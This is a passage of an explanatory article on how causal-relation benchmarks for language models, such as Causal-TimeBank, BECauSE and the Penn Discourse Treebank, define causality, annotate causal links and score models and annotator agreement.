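# How causal-relation benchmarks for language models define causality

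## What a causal label in a text records

Causal-relation benchmarks are collections of text in which people have marked which events cause which. Researchers ask a language model about the same events in the same text and score its answers against the human labels. Cui, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality*, sorted 37 benchmarks in this area, ranging from about a hundred entries to hundreds of millions. The people who built them did not share a definition of causation.

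Most readers of "He left. He wasn't feeling well." conclude that the man left because he felt ill, although no word in the text signals it. In *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events*, Mirza (2016) instructs annotators to record a causal link, a directed relation from a cause to an effect, only where an explicit causal construction joins two events in one sentence, so this pair gets no link. It would get none in *The Causal News Corpus* (2022) either, which requires cause and effect to be in the same sentence. Annotators of the Penn Discourse Treebank, however, also label relations between neighbouring sentences that have no connective, and those working on *CaTeRS* (Mostafazadeh, Grealish and colleagues, 2016) looked for commonsense relations across a whole five-sentence story. Both of these schemes allow a causal label here. If the text were "He left because he wasn't feeling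 well", Mirza's annotators would record a link too, even though the events are the same.

Mirza attributes the disagreement to the lack of a common definition, saying that researchers in language processing broadly agree on how to model the order of events in time but not on how to model causation. As a result, *The Causal News Corpus* says, users cannot properly compare models across datasets.

### Asserted, inferred and real causation

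A writer asserts an explicit causal relation by using a causal marker, a word or fixed expression such as "because of", "so that" or the verb "cause". To label the relation, an annotator has to understand the sentence but need not check the facts. *Annotating Causal Language Using Corpus Lexicography of Constructions* (Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell, 2015) describes its scheme as covering "causal language (not metaphysical causality)". Mirza's guidelines give the example "An earthquake in North America was linked to a tsunami in Japan." Annotators who follow the guidelines draw a link from the tsunami to the earthquake. In geology the causation usually runs the other way, from undersea earthquakes to tsunamis, but this does not affect whether the label is correct.

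A causal relation is implicit when no marker such as "because" states it and the reader has to infer it. If a text says that a man mentioned being ill and then left, readers may infer from what they know about illness that he left because of it. But he may have left because he was bored and mentioned his health to be polite. In that case, an annotator who marked the illness as the cause would have recorded a false relation, even though the inference was reasonable.

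Annotators cannot tell from the wording alone whether the illness really made him leave. They would need outside evidence, such as the man's own account or his behaviour on other days, and for news articles they seldom have any. For invented stories, there is no fact beyond the text to find.

In practice, asserting a causal relation is hard to separate from inferring one. Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell (2017), in *The BECauSE Corpus 2.0*, point out that causal language overlaps with the language of time order and correlation, which makes it hard to tell when a writer chiefly means causation. Mirza's annotators may count "since", "as" and even "and" as causal if the context supports it, but never "after" or "when". Both Mirza and Mostafazadeh and colleagues also cite the linguists Ad Neeleman and Hans van de Koot for the point that language encodes only part of the notion of causation people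 use to understand the world. The verb "kill", for instance, combines causing and dying in one word, and Mirza's guidelines leave such verbs out. A missing causal link in an answer key is therefore weak evidence that the writer had no causal relation in mind.

This affects what researchers can conclude from event causality identification, a common test of causal reasoning in language models. The task is to decide whether one event mentioned in a text causes another. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, class it under "semantic causality", which covers relations that a text expresses or implies and that a reader can identify from the context alone. They distinguish this from predicting what an action would bring about and from working out what would have happened otherwise. A model can match the answer key because it has learned how people use "because",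 or because illness and leaving early often occur together in its training text. Neither requires it to work out what a man who left early because he was ill would have done had he been well. A model that answers "causal" where the key has no link may have reasoned badly, or it may have drawn an inference that the guidelines told annotators to ignore.

### The theories behind the schemes

Mirza et al. and Mostafazadeh et al. both cite the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual account, the probabilistic contrast model from psychology, and force dynamics, which began in linguistics.

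On the counterfactual account, a cause makes a difference to what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives Lewis's definition for two distinct events that both occurred: the later one causally depends on the earlier if it would not have occurred without it. The man's leaving depends on his illness if he would have stayed had he felt well. This test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The shooter caused the death, but the dictator would have died even if the shooter had not taken aim. Lewis handled such cases by counting a chain of dependences as causation. The death depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on the shooter's aiming. Annotators who use the counterfactual test have to imagine the alternative themselves, since a text rarely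 describes what did not happen.

Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, start from frequencies instead. Their probabilistic contrast is the difference that a candidate cause makes to the probability of the effect:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

Suppose the man felt ill on 10 working days last year and left early on 8 of them, and also left early on 22 of the other 220 days. Then ΔP = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Buehner et al. (2003) interpret a clearly positive value as a cause that produces the effect, a clearly negative value as a cause that prevents it, and a value near zero as no causal relation.

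People compute the contrast over a "focal set", the range of occasions they have in mind. Among ordinary occasions in a forest, fires are more frequent when lightning strikes, so lightning is a cause. Oxygen is present on all of these occasions, so there is nothing to compare it with. People treat it as an enabling condition because they know of other settings in which its absence prevents a fire. In a laboratory that normally excludes oxygen, an oxygen leak could count as the cause. Cheng and Novick also warn that covariation is necessary but not sufficient for causation, since a falling barometer precedes storms without causing them. This account is difficult to apply to annotation because a story describes one occasion and contains no frequencies. Annotators supply these from everyday knowledge, and their judgement that one event makes another likely, possible or unlikely in a given situation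 is a commonsense contingency.

Force dynamics explains causation in terms of opposing forces. In *Force Dynamics in Language and Cognition*, Talmy (2000) describes an entity in focus, the Agonist, which has a natural tendency towards motion or rest, and an Antagonist that opposes it. "The ball kept rolling because of the wind blowing on it" describes causing, because the ball tends towards rest and the stronger wind overcomes that tendency. "The plug's coming loose let the water flow from the tank" describes letting, because the obstacle gives way and the water flows as it already tended to.

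The psychologist Phillip Wolff turned these ideas into a model of three causal concepts. *Causal reasoning with forces* (Wolff and Barbey, 2015) illustrates the concepts with a motorboat, a buoy and a bank of fans. The boat is the "patient", the thing acted on, and the result in question is reaching the buoy.

| Type | Does the patient tend towards the result? | Do the two forces agree? | Does the result occur? | Boat example |
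|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAUSE | No | No | Yes | The boat heads away from the buoy and the fans push it back there |
| ENABLE (or HELP) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The boat heads for the buoy and the fans push it along |
| PREVENT | Yes | No | No | The boat heads for the buoy and the fans push it away |

The forces can also be psychological or social, such as an intention or peer pressure. In *Representing Causation*, Wolff (2007) tested the model by asking participants to categorise animations whose movements came from a physics simulator. Their descriptions closely matched the model's predictions. Wolff argues that, unlike the counterfactual and probabilistic models, it explains how people recognise a cause from a single observation. The model also suits annotation schemes because English has verbs for each type: "force" and "prompt" for CAUSE, "allow" and "permit" for ENABLE, and "block" and "hinder"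 for PREVENT.

The choice of theory changes the labels. Under Lewis's definition, the forest fire depends on oxygen just as it depends on lightning, while Cheng and Novick call only the lightning a "cause". If a scheme has no ENABLE category, its annotators must either label conditions like oxygen as causes or leave them out. Mirza's guidelines cover all three of Wolff's types but record them with one kind of link, so "The purchase prevented a future transfer" yields a causal link from the purchase to a transfer that never happened. Copley, Wolff and Shepard hypothesize that connectives such as "because" express dependence between propositions, whereas causal verbs describe how events interact. If they are right, a corpus that pools connectives and causal verbs mixes two concepts.

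### How annotators make an answer key

The designers of a corpus choose texts and write guidelines that turn a theory or an intuition into a test annotators can apply quickly. Mirza describes one such test, from the computational linguist Steven Bethard and colleagues. Their annotators checked whether "and as a result" could replace the "and" joining two events. It can in "Fuel tanks had leaked and contaminated the soil", so the leak counts as the cause of the contamination. Annotators agreed only moderately on this simple test, partly because such phrases also have non-causal readings.

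Designers must also decide what a link can connect. The benchmarks that Cui and colleagues list use words, phrases, clauses or whole sentences. Many event-based schemes start from TimeML, an annotation standard for time in text. TimeML defines an event as any situation, including a process or a state, that happens or holds at a point in time or over an interval. Events can be named by verbs, nouns ("the collapse"), adjectives and phrases such as "on board". Under this definition, "left" and "feeling" are both event mentions. Mostafazadeh and colleagues narrow it to situations that happen or occur, but make an exception for states that follow "be", such as "hungry" in "He was really hungry". These decisions can matter a great deal because annotators cannot link an event that nobody has marked. When Mirza's team added 137 overlooked events to an existing corpus, the number of causal links grew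 by around 56%.

Annotators then label the texts. Several people label some of the texts so that the designers can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely independent annotators' labels match. Where labels differ, an adjudicator, often a senior annotator, may choose the final one. Projects often have the resources to do this for only a few texts. Mirza reports agreement between two annotators, measured on 5 of 183 documents. For CaTeRS, one main expert labelled all 320 stories, at about 11 minutes each, and four experts labelled a shared batch of 20, so most of the labels reflect one person's reading.

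### Measuring scores and agreement

Researchers usually score a model's causal answers with precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the model's "causal" answers that the key also marks causal. Recall is the share of the key's causal links that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the key marks 10 of 100 event pairs as causal, and a model answers "causal" for 20 pairs and 8 of those answers are correct, its precision is 8/20 = 0.40, its recall is 8/10 = 0.80, and its F1 is 0.64/1.20, or about 0.53. Its accuracy is 0.86, which is lower than the 0.90 a model would get by never answering "causal", even though that model would find no causal links. A weakness of F1 is that it shifts with the proportion of causal pairs. A model that always answers "causal" scores 0.18 here, but would score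 0.67 if half the pairs were causal.

For agreement between annotators, the usual measure is kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ana marks 20 of 100 pairs as causal and Ben marks 25. They agree on 15 causal pairs and 70 non-causal ones, so observed agreement is 0.85. If each had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, expected agreement would be 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, close to the 0.556 that Bethard's annotators reached.

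The Dice coefficient leaves out the pairs that both annotators called non-causal. It is twice the number of shared causal labels divided by the total number of causal labels the two annotators gave, here 30/45, or about 0.67. This equals Ben's F1 score if Ana's labels are the answer key. Dice suits tasks in which annotators pick links out of running text without a preset list of candidate pairs.

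Mirza reports a Dice coefficient of 0.73 for causal links, and Mostafazadeh and colleagues report 0.49 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. These figures can't establish that people agree more readily about marked causation than about commonsense causation, though they may well do so. Dice doesn't correct for chance agreement, and the kappa covers temporal and causal links together, counting only events that all the annotators had picked out. Annotators can also agree perfectly on a false label, for example if two of them both draw a causal link from the Japanese tsunami to the American earthquake.

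## Causation stated by a marker: Causal-TimeBank and BECauSE

Causal-TimeBank and BECauSE are corpora, mostly of news articles, in which annotators aimed to label only the causal relations that a writer states explicitly. A group at the Italian research institute FBK released Causal-TimeBank in 2014, and researchers have often used it since to test event causality identification. Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell at Carnegie Mellon University published the first version of BECauSE (the Bank of Effects and Causes Stated Explicitly) in 2015 and a larger one, BECauSE 2.0, in 2017. The two corpora differ in which words count as stating causation and in what those words can connect.

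### How Causal-TimeBank records a link

The FBK group started from TimeBank, a news corpus already annotated with event mentions and their order in time. *Annotating causality in the TempEval-3 corpus* (Mirza, Sprugnoli and colleagues, 2014) sets out guidelines for adding causation in the same format. Annotators look for a causal marker that joins two events. If the marker is a preposition, a conjunction or a similar connective, they tag the whole expression as a C-SIGNAL. They then draw a causal link, called a CLINK, from the cause (the "source") to the effect (the "target") and note which C-SIGNAL marks it.

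In "The building collapsed because of the earthquake", the C-SIGNAL is "because of" and the CLINK runs from "earthquake" to "collapsed". The direction is the same if the sentence opens with "Because of the earthquake". When a verb such as "caused" states the relation, there is no C-SIGNAL. Each CLINK joins only two events, so a sentence that gives two reasons for a fall in shipments gets two CLINKs.

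The guidelines admit five kinds of construction:

| Construction | Typical markers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causative verb followed by a noun | "cause", "enable", "prevent" | "The purchase enabled the diversification of their business" |
| Causative verb followed by a second verb | "cause", "force", "let", "help", "keep" | "The blast caused the boat to heel violently" |
| "Affect" verb | "affect", "influence", "determine", "change" | "Ogun ACN crisis affects the launch of the All Progressives Congress" |
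| "Link" verb | "link", "lead", "depend on" | "An earthquake in North America was linked to a tsunami in Japan" |
| C-SIGNAL | "because of", "due to", "since", "so that", "therefore", "the reason why" | "It cut the dividend due to its third-quarter loss" |

The causative verbs follow Wolff's three types of causation, with 25 verbs for causing, 7 for enabling and 17 for preventing. A CLINK does not record the type, so annotators need not decide whether one event caused, enabled or prevented another. For doubtful enabling verbs, Mirza suggests rephrasing the sentence with "cause". "The board authorized the purchase of the stocks" can become "The authorization of the board caused the stocks to be purchased", so "authorize" counts as a causative verb.

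Besides verbs like "kill", the 2014 guidelines exclude three conjunctions. "And" is excluded because it is ambiguous. For "after" and "when", annotators must record only a temporal relation, even where the context suggests causation. Mirza's later version of the guidelines allows "and" but still excludes the other two.

The guidelines treat a denied causal claim, such as "Serotonin deficiency may not cause depression", as a causal construction and record the negation in a separate polarity attribute on the verb. As Mirza describes it, the CLINK holds only an identifier, the two events and the C-SIGNAL, so a researcher who reads only the links cannot tell a denied relation from an asserted one. Such cases are probably rare. *PubMedCausal* (2026), a corpus of biomedical text, avoids the problem by telling annotators to leave out denied relations, though they keep statements that one thing reduced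 or prevented another.

### The automatic pass and the released corpus

There are two sets of figures for this scheme. The first comes from a program that Mirza and colleagues wrote to try out their guidelines on TimeBank and a second news corpus, about 100,000 words in all. The program parsed each sentence, used an existing tool to classify words like "since" as causal or temporal, and added a CLINK wherever a listed marker was grammatically connected to two event mentions. The researchers checked the resulting 173 links by hand and judged 105 correct, a precision of 0.61.

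Many of the program's errors involved grammar. One news report said that an airline "withdrew its offer to acquire Mesa Airlines because" the other carrier had not responded. The program attached "because" to the nearest verb, "acquire", and so marked the lack of response as the cause of the acquisition rather than the withdrawal. For verbs of prevention, only 4 of 18 links were correct. Most of the listed markers were usually non-causal. The program found 1,242 occurrences of the listed connectives and classified 194 of them as causal. The 36 uses of "affect" verbs produced no links, mainly because they seldom joined two events. In one sentence, for example, large stocks influenced a share index.

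When the team compared the program with manual labels on 100 TimeBank documents, its precision was 0.42 and its recall 0.23. The program's marker list and parser were therefore a poor substitute for annotators, even though the guidelines are largely a list of markers.

The second set of figures describes the hand-annotated corpus that researchers now use. Mirza and Tonelli (2014), in *An Analysis of Causality between Events and its Relation to Temporal Information*, report 318 CLINKs and 171 C-SIGNALs in 183 documents with 6,811 event mentions. FBK's download page gives the same counts. Later papers sometimes give slightly different counts, such as the 184 documents and 6,813 events listed in *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* (2024). Explicit causation is sparse in these articles. The corpus has 5,118 temporal links but only 318 causal ones, and 74 of the documents contain no causal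 link. Mirza and Tonelli (2016), in *CATENA*, applied the guidelines to 20 more news articles and found only 26 causal links.

Mirza breaks the 318 links down by marker: 180 have causal signals, 115 have verbs, and about 23 have neither. The scheme still requires considerable judgement. Annotators tagged "because" as causal in 40 of its 43 occurrences, but "by" in only 20 of 296 and "and" in 5 of 1,045.

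The verb with the most links is "reflect", with 17, as in "The third-quarter net income fell 22%, reflecting the damages from Hurricane Hugo". Seven links depend on "follow", as in "A steep rise in world oil prices followed the Kuwait invasion", although Mirza notes that this verb may express only order in time. Six depend on "in the wake of". The guidelines would have forbidden a link if the journalist had written that prices rose after the invasion. The rule therefore excludes only the word "after", and the corpus still contains causation expressed through time.

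The 23 links without a listed marker fit the idea of explicit causation even less well. One is in "The downturn all across Asia means that people are not spending here". Mirza's printed version of this example marks the spending as the cause and the downturn as the effect, which appears to reverse the sentence's meaning.

Annotators also missed links that they should have marked under their own guidelines. Mirza checked 11 links that a later rule-based program had marked but the answer key lacked, and judged 7 of them to be real. Mirza and Tonelli likewise found that their classifier's apparent false positives for causal signals were signals that the annotators had overlooked. Some answers counted as over-attribution on this corpus may therefore be correct under the corpus's own rules.

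### Links between sentences and pairs without links

Both the 2014 guidelines and Mirza's later version restrict CLINKs to two events in the same sentence. Yet *DAPrompt* (2023), a study of event causality identification, counts 300 causal pairs within a sentence and 18 across sentences. The cross-sentence pairs are there because the released corpus follows a looser rule. The Mirza and Tonelli paper that accompanied the release reports that annotators linked events within and across sentences, provided a causal construction was present.

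The word "so" may account for some of the 18. The manual corpus has nine links for "so", while the automatic program drew none, mostly because "so" tends to connect a sentence to the one before. "He left. He wasn't feeling well." still gets no link, but "He wasn't feeling well. So he left." could get one.

The 18 links between sentences seldom matter in practice. *ERGO* (2022) and *DAPrompt* both leave them out because there are so few, and score models only on pairs within a sentence.

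A larger difficulty is that annotators marked only causal links. Unlinked pairs count as non-causal, and researchers have to decide which of them to include. ERGO and DAPrompt both report 7,608 event pairs. Mirza paired each event mention with every other in the same sentence and the next, which gives 28,058. Both sets contain the same 318 causal links, which make up 4.2% of the first and 1.1% of the second. A model that always answered "causal" would have an F1 of 0.08 on the first set and 0.02 on the second. Webis' *CausalTimeBank (CTB)*, part of a benchmark suite, repackages the corpus again as 2,201 sentences, 316 of them for testing. A score on Causal-TimeBank means little unless researchers report how they chose the pairs.

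### What BECauSE counts as causal language

BECauSE defines causal language by its meaning and lets annotators accept any fixed expression that conveys that meaning. Dunietz and colleagues define it as any construction that presents one event, state, action or entity as promoting or hindering another, with at least one word that signals this. Annotators do not mark the phrase "flu virus" as causal, although a flu virus causes flu, because no word in the phrase states the causation.

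In BECauSE, annotators mark a connective, a cause and an effect for each instance. The connective consists of the words that appear in every use of the construction, even if other words separate them, such as "prevent" and "from" in "The noise prevented her from sleeping". The cause and effect are usually whole phrases or clauses, whereas Causal-TimeBank marks single event mentions. The cause or the effect may be missing in BECauSE, for example when a passive sentence does not name the cause.

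BECauSE 2.0 added a fourth span, the means. In the first version, the cause in "I caused a commotion by shattering a glass" was the shattering, but the cause in "I caused a commotion" would have been "I". The researchers found it odd that adding a "by" phrase changed the cause, so in version 2.0 the cause is "I" in both sentences and "shattering a glass" is the means.

Annotators also assign one of three types:

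- Consequence: the cause leads naturally to the effect, as in "We are in serious economic trouble because of inadequate regulation".
- Motivation: someone perceives the cause and therefore thinks, feels or chooses something, as in "We don't have much time, so let's move quickly".
- Purpose: someone chooses the effect in order to bring the cause about, as in "Coach them in handling complaints so that they can resolve problems immediately".

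For purpose relations, BECauSE labels the goal as the cause. The quick resolutions are therefore the cause of the coaching, because the wish for them prompts it, even though the coaching comes earlier and may well produce them. *Financial Document Causality Detection Shared Task (FinCausal 2020)* (2020), which also relies on connectives, labels "in order to" the same way. A model that answered with the order of events in the world would get the direction wrong under both schemes.

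BECauSE's Motivation category fits a case that Causal-TimeBank handles awkwardly. In one article, analysts questioned the impact of a retirement package because few jobs would be eliminated. The CLINK therefore runs from a future event to a past one. Of the 103 CLINKs that also have a temporal link, six put the effect before the cause. Mirza explains that the real cause was the analysts' knowledge of what would happen to the jobs. Motivation can express this because it is defined in terms of what someone perceives, while a CLINK can only connect two event mentions.

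Finally, each instance has a degree: Facilitate if the cause promotes the effect and Inhibit if it hinders it. Dunietz and colleagues considered Wolff's three categories, but their annotators could reliably distinguish only positive from negative causation. "The storm caused the delay" and "The ruling allowed the delay" are therefore both labeled Facilitate.

BECauSE 2.0 contains 1,803 causal instances: 994 of Consequence, 537 of Motivation and 272 of Purpose. Motivation and Purpose, which concern people's reasons and aims, make up nearly 45% of the total. The researchers find this striking, but note that many of their texts deal with politics and economics. The corpus draws on *New York Times* reports from Washington, *Wall Street Journal* articles and congressional hearings on financial regulation. The proportions might be different in a corpus about weather or disease.

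### Overlapping relations and the five tests

English often expresses causation with words that mainly mean something else. "Let" can mean allowing something to happen, which is causal, or giving verbal permission, which is not, or a mixture of the two. Annotators had to choose one meaning in the first version of BECauSE, and Dunietz and colleagues later counted 210 instances in which the choice was arbitrary. In version 2.0, annotators can give an instance both a causal type and one or more of seven overlapping relations. They also label these relations when the same construction appears without a causal meaning.

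| Overlapping relation | Example | Causal | Not causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | "After I drank some water, I felt much better" | 255 | 463 |
| Correlation | "The more he complained, the less his captors fed him" | 12 | 5 |
| Hypothetical | "If it rains, the match will stop" | 121 | 24 |
| Obligation or permission | "The ruling allows the police to enter your home" | 72 | 27 |
| Creation or termination | "The run on Bear Stearns created a crisis" | 41 | 43 |
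| Extremity or sufficiency | "So offensive that I left" | 62 | 0 |
| Context | "Without your support, the campaign will fail" | 32 | 25 |

The 5,380 sentences contain 583 non-causal instances. Annotators labelled only constructions that could carry a causal meaning, not every expression of time or condition. They labelled "without" in the example above but ignored it in "we left without saying goodbye". The counts therefore don't show that a third of all temporal language is causal. The same rule explains the zero for extremity, since annotators considered only phrases that go on to state a result, which excluded "so loud" on its own.

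The figure for conditionals is more informative because any "if" sentence could in principle be causal, so annotators labelled all of them except those with "even if". Dunietz and colleagues report that 84% are causal, though their table gives 121 of 145, or 83%. Including "even if" sentences lowers the share to 77%. "If he comes, he'll bring his wife" is one of the non-causal conditionals, because his coming does not make him bring her.

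To settle doubtful cases, annotators had five tests:

- Why: could a reader of the sentence answer a "why" question about the effect? If not, it is not causal.
- Temporal order: does the text assert that the cause comes first? If not, it is not causal.
- Counterfactual: would the effect have been just as probable without the cause? If so, it is not causal.
- Asymmetry: could one just as easily claim that the cause and effect are the other way round? If so, it is not causal.
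- Paraphrase: does the sentence still make sense when reworded with "because of" or "causes"? A yes suggests that it is causal.

"After I drank some water, I felt much better" passes all five tests on an ordinary reading. "After I drank some water, the phone rang" passes the temporal order test but fails the counterfactual one, because the phone would have been just as likely to ring without the drink. The counterfactual test concerns probability, so it is closer to Cheng and Novick's contrast than to Lewis's definition. The shooter would also fail this test as the cause of the dictator's death if a second assassin stood ready. Annotators would rarely run into this problem, because they used the tests only for ambiguous wording, and "The shot caused his death" is not ambiguous.

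The researchers took most of these tests from Cécile Grivaz's 2010 study of causal judgements in French texts. According to Dunietz and colleagues, Grivaz found that annotators struggled to make yes-or-no decisions with the standard philosophical tests, and she proposed other criteria. Mirza adds that temporal order was one feature that helped people rule out non-causal cases.

BECauSE 2.0's use of Grivaz's tests weakens the claim that BECauSE covers only causal language. In 2015 its creators objected that many of Grivaz's criteria concern how people recognise causation in the world, whereas they wanted to study how writers invoke it. They left out "after" for the same reason, since a reader recognises the causation in the water example from knowledge about water and thirst. BECauSE 2.0 includes such sentences and uses Grivaz's tests to judge them. The 255 causal instances with a temporal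 overlap make up 14% of its causal labels, and at least some of them depend on commonsense contingency as well as wording.

The non-causal instances in BECauSE help distinguish models that use context from those that rely on the connective alone, because a model that treated every labelled temporal connective as causal would be right only 36% of the time. In Causal-TimeBank, no annotator recorded a decision that an unlinked pair was non-causal. How researchers package the data also affects its usefulness for testing. Webis' *BECauSE 2.0* has 453 training items and 17 test items, so a single answer changes a model's accuracy by about six percentage points. It also gives the size of the corpus as 1,803 sentences, but that figure is the number of causal instances.

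### Where the two schemes disagree

The two schemes treat "linked to" and "after" in opposite ways. Causal-TimeBank lists "link" among its markers and draws a CLINK between the earthquake and the tsunami. BECauSE excludes "Smoking is linked to cancer" because the sentence does not specify what sort of link. For "After I drank some water, I felt much better", BECauSE 2.0 records a causal instance that overlaps with a temporal one, while Causal-TimeBank records only the order of events. *Financial Document Causality Detection Shared Task (FinCausal 2020)*, like BECauSE 2.0, accepts "after" as causal in a sentence about a man who was 60 million yuan in debt after losing 9,000 bitcoins, because the loss triggered the debt.

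"Linked to" suggests a causal connection without committing the writer to one, and "after" leaves the reader to infer it. Each scheme allows one of these kinds of vagueness and excludes the other, and both choices are reasonable.

The schemes also differ on "convince". Causal-TimeBank includes it among the verbs of causing, so "The visit convinced them to stay" gets a CLINK. BECauSE excludes it, along with "kill", as a verb that contains the means or result of the causation. BECauSE does cover "I prevented a fire", because it accepts a person as a cause, standing in for whatever the person did. Causal-TimeBank does not, because a CLINK needs an event at each end and "I" is not an event. Causal-TimeBank also misses conditionals, since "if" is not among its markers.

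Even "because" does not always mark a cause. In "She must have met him before, because she recognized him yesterday", the recognition is evidence of the earlier meeting, not its cause. The first version of BECauSE had a fourth type, Inference, for such sentences, but version 2.0 drops them as not strictly causal. The Causal-TimeBank guidelines list "because" as a causal signal and make no exception for evidence. A model that had learned either scheme perfectly would therefore lose marks on the other, even if it understood every sentence.

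### The case for markers and the cost

The main argument for labeling only marked causation is that annotators do not have to decide what causation is. Mirza and Tonelli also left out implicit relations because these can be highly ambiguous and would probably have lowered inter-annotator agreement.

Annotators agreed fairly well in both corpora, but the evidence for Causal-TimeBank is thin. Its Dice coefficients, 0.73 for CLINKs and 0.84 for C-SIGNALs, come from only five documents. At the corpus's average rate, these would contain about five signals and nine links, so one more disagreement would have changed either figure noticeably. Dunietz and colleagues tested BECauSE 2.0 on 260 sentences with 98 causal instances. Their two annotators reached an F1 of 0.77 on which connectives are causal and a kappa of 0.70 on the type of causation. The kappa covers only connectives that both annotators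 marked, so it leaves out cases in which only one of them saw causation.

The development of BECauSE suggests that this agreement does not come from intuition. For the first version, Dunietz and colleagues spent several weeks training an annotator with more than 30 years' experience, using only a written manual. The kappa between this annotator and the lead researcher on the type of causation was 0.25, and the annotator found the work torturous and remained unsure of the answers. The team then compiled a "constructicon", a catalogue of 166 causal constructions that specifies which senses of each connective count as causal and which words to mark. After about a day of training with it, a much less experienced annotator reached a kappa of 0.82. The two tests used different sentences, so the true improvement may be smaller.

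Annotators can agree simply because the catalogue's designers have already made the decisions for them. Dunietz and colleagues raise this objection themselves, drawing on the computational linguist Stefan Riezler. If the designers' line between causal and non-causal language is arbitrary, annotators who follow the catalogue will reproduce it faithfully. Dunietz and colleagues reply that the early disagreement does not show that the categories are empty either, because people can use a language well without being able to analyse it, much as a baseball player can swing a bat without knowing the physics. They judge a scheme by its usefulness, for instance in extracting information from text. That is a reasonable defence of the corpus as a tool, but not a reason to treat its labels as a standard for causal reasoning.

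A marker-based answer key also rewards models for finding markers. Mirza and Tonelli trained a classifier on Causal-TimeBank that found 35% of the causal links (F1 0.48) when given human-tagged C-SIGNALs, and 13% (F1 0.21) without them. The classifier was simple by present standards, and language models have far more knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that the marker provides much of the answer. The rest is often a matter of grammar, such as working out that the airline withdrew its offer because of the silence.

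This approach excludes unmarked causation, as in Dunietz and colleagues' example "He left. He wasn't feeling well." It also excludes some marked causation. They tried to include phrases such as "angry about the equipment we broke", which they consider clearly causal, but gave up because they could not separate them from phrases like "fought over a teddy bear", where "over" introduces what the fight was for. They also left out "We went to war based on bad intelligence".

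Annotating only causation that has a marker probably misses many causal relations. Dunietz and colleagues report that just over 12% of explicit connectives in the Penn Discourse Treebank are causal, compared with nearly 26% of implicit relations, which have no connective. Writers seem to leave causation unstated quite often, perhaps because readers can easily infer it. *PubMedCausal* therefore has annotators record unmarked causation as well and label each relation as explicit or implicit, so a model can be scored on each type separately.

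## Causation as a link between clauses: the Penn Discourse Treebank

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) is a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators labelled how clauses and sentences are related. One clause may give an example of another, contrast with it, follow it in time or explain it, so causation is one relation among many. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere released version 2 in 2008 and version 3 in 2019. The labels cover both relations marked by a word such as "because" and relations that the text leaves unstated. Researchers often use the corpus to test whether language models can infer the unstated ones.

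Each relation joins two stretches of text that express events, states, facts or propositions. Prasad, Webber and Joshi (2014) explain in *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation* that they did not commit to any theory of how a whole text is organised.

### How annotators label a relation

The simplest case is a sentence with a connective, such as "He left because he wasn't feeling well". *The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual* (Prasad, Miltsakaki and colleagues, 2007) lists 100 explicit connectives in the corpus, mainly conjunctions such as "because" and adverbials such as "as a result". The annotator finds the connective and marks its two arguments. Arg2 is the clause the connective belongs to grammatically ("he wasn't feeling well"), and Arg1 is the other clause ("He left"). These labels stay the same if the sentence begins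 "Because he wasn't feeling well". The annotator then chooses a sense for the connective, here "reason", which means that Arg2 gives the cause.

If two neighbouring sentences have no connective between them, the annotator tries to insert one. An article about investment funds reports that some "have raised their cash positions to record levels", then continues, "High cash positions help buffer a fund when the market falls". The annotator recorded "Implicit = because" and again chose the label "reason". The pair "He left. He wasn't feeling well." would get the same label.

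Sometimes no connective fits, and annotators then choose among three other labels:

| Label | When annotators use it | Number in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A connective joins the arguments | 18,459 |
| Implicit | There is no connective, but the annotator can insert one | 16,053 |
| AltLex | Other words already express the relation, so a connective would be redundant | 624 |
| EntRel | The second sentence only adds information about someone or something in the first | 5,210 |
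| NoRel | The annotator finds no relation between the sentences | 254 |

AltLex is short for "alternative lexicalisation". In an article about General Motors closing factories, a sentence begins "One reason is mounting competition", so adding "because" would be redundant. EntRel is short for "entity relation". One article reports that Pierre Vinken will join a company's board, then that he is chairman of a Dutch publisher. The second sentence describes him but does not explain the appointment.

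Annotators also mark who makes a claim. About a third of the explicit and implicit relations involve a source named in the text, such as the analyst who predicted that defence contractors could not keep winning contracts on their current terms because "the pain is too great". The annotation attributes this explanation to the analyst and not the journalist, a distinction that Causal-TimeBank links do not record.

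### Causal relations that go unrecorded

Annotators could insert connectives only between adjacent sentences. In "He left. The meeting went on for an hour. He wasn't feeling well.", they could not mark the third sentence as the reason for the first. Prasad and colleagues decided that searching for links between non-adjacent sentences would add too much to an already expensive project.

To save time and money, the annotators also skipped implicit relations between paragraphs. For example, one column in the corpus ends a paragraph by calling a 1% credit-card fee the best bargain for travellers, and the next paragraph explains why, but the annotators recorded no relation between the two. Prasad, Forbes Riley and Lee (2017), in *Towards Full Text Shallow Discourse Relation Annotation*, call this a significant gap. They labelled such relations in a small part of the corpus, but version 3 does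 not include those labels.

The annotation also omits implied relations in sentences that already have a connective. The manual gives the example "If the light is red, stop. Otherwise you'll get a ticket." Annotators label "otherwise" but not the unstated "because", though they would have labelled both if the writer had put "because otherwise". The labelling of AltLex relations is incomplete too, because annotators noticed them only when an inserted connective sounded redundant. They labelled 15 uses of "that means" and never examined another 18.

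The scheme also excludes some explicitly marked causation. "The building collapsed because of the earthquake" gets a causal link in Causal-TimeBank but no relation in PDTB-2, whose annotators ignored "because of". PDTB-2 also doesn't treat the verb "cause" as a connective. Two events without a causal label in PDTB-2 may therefore be causally related, even when the writer states the relation explicitly.

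### The Contingency senses

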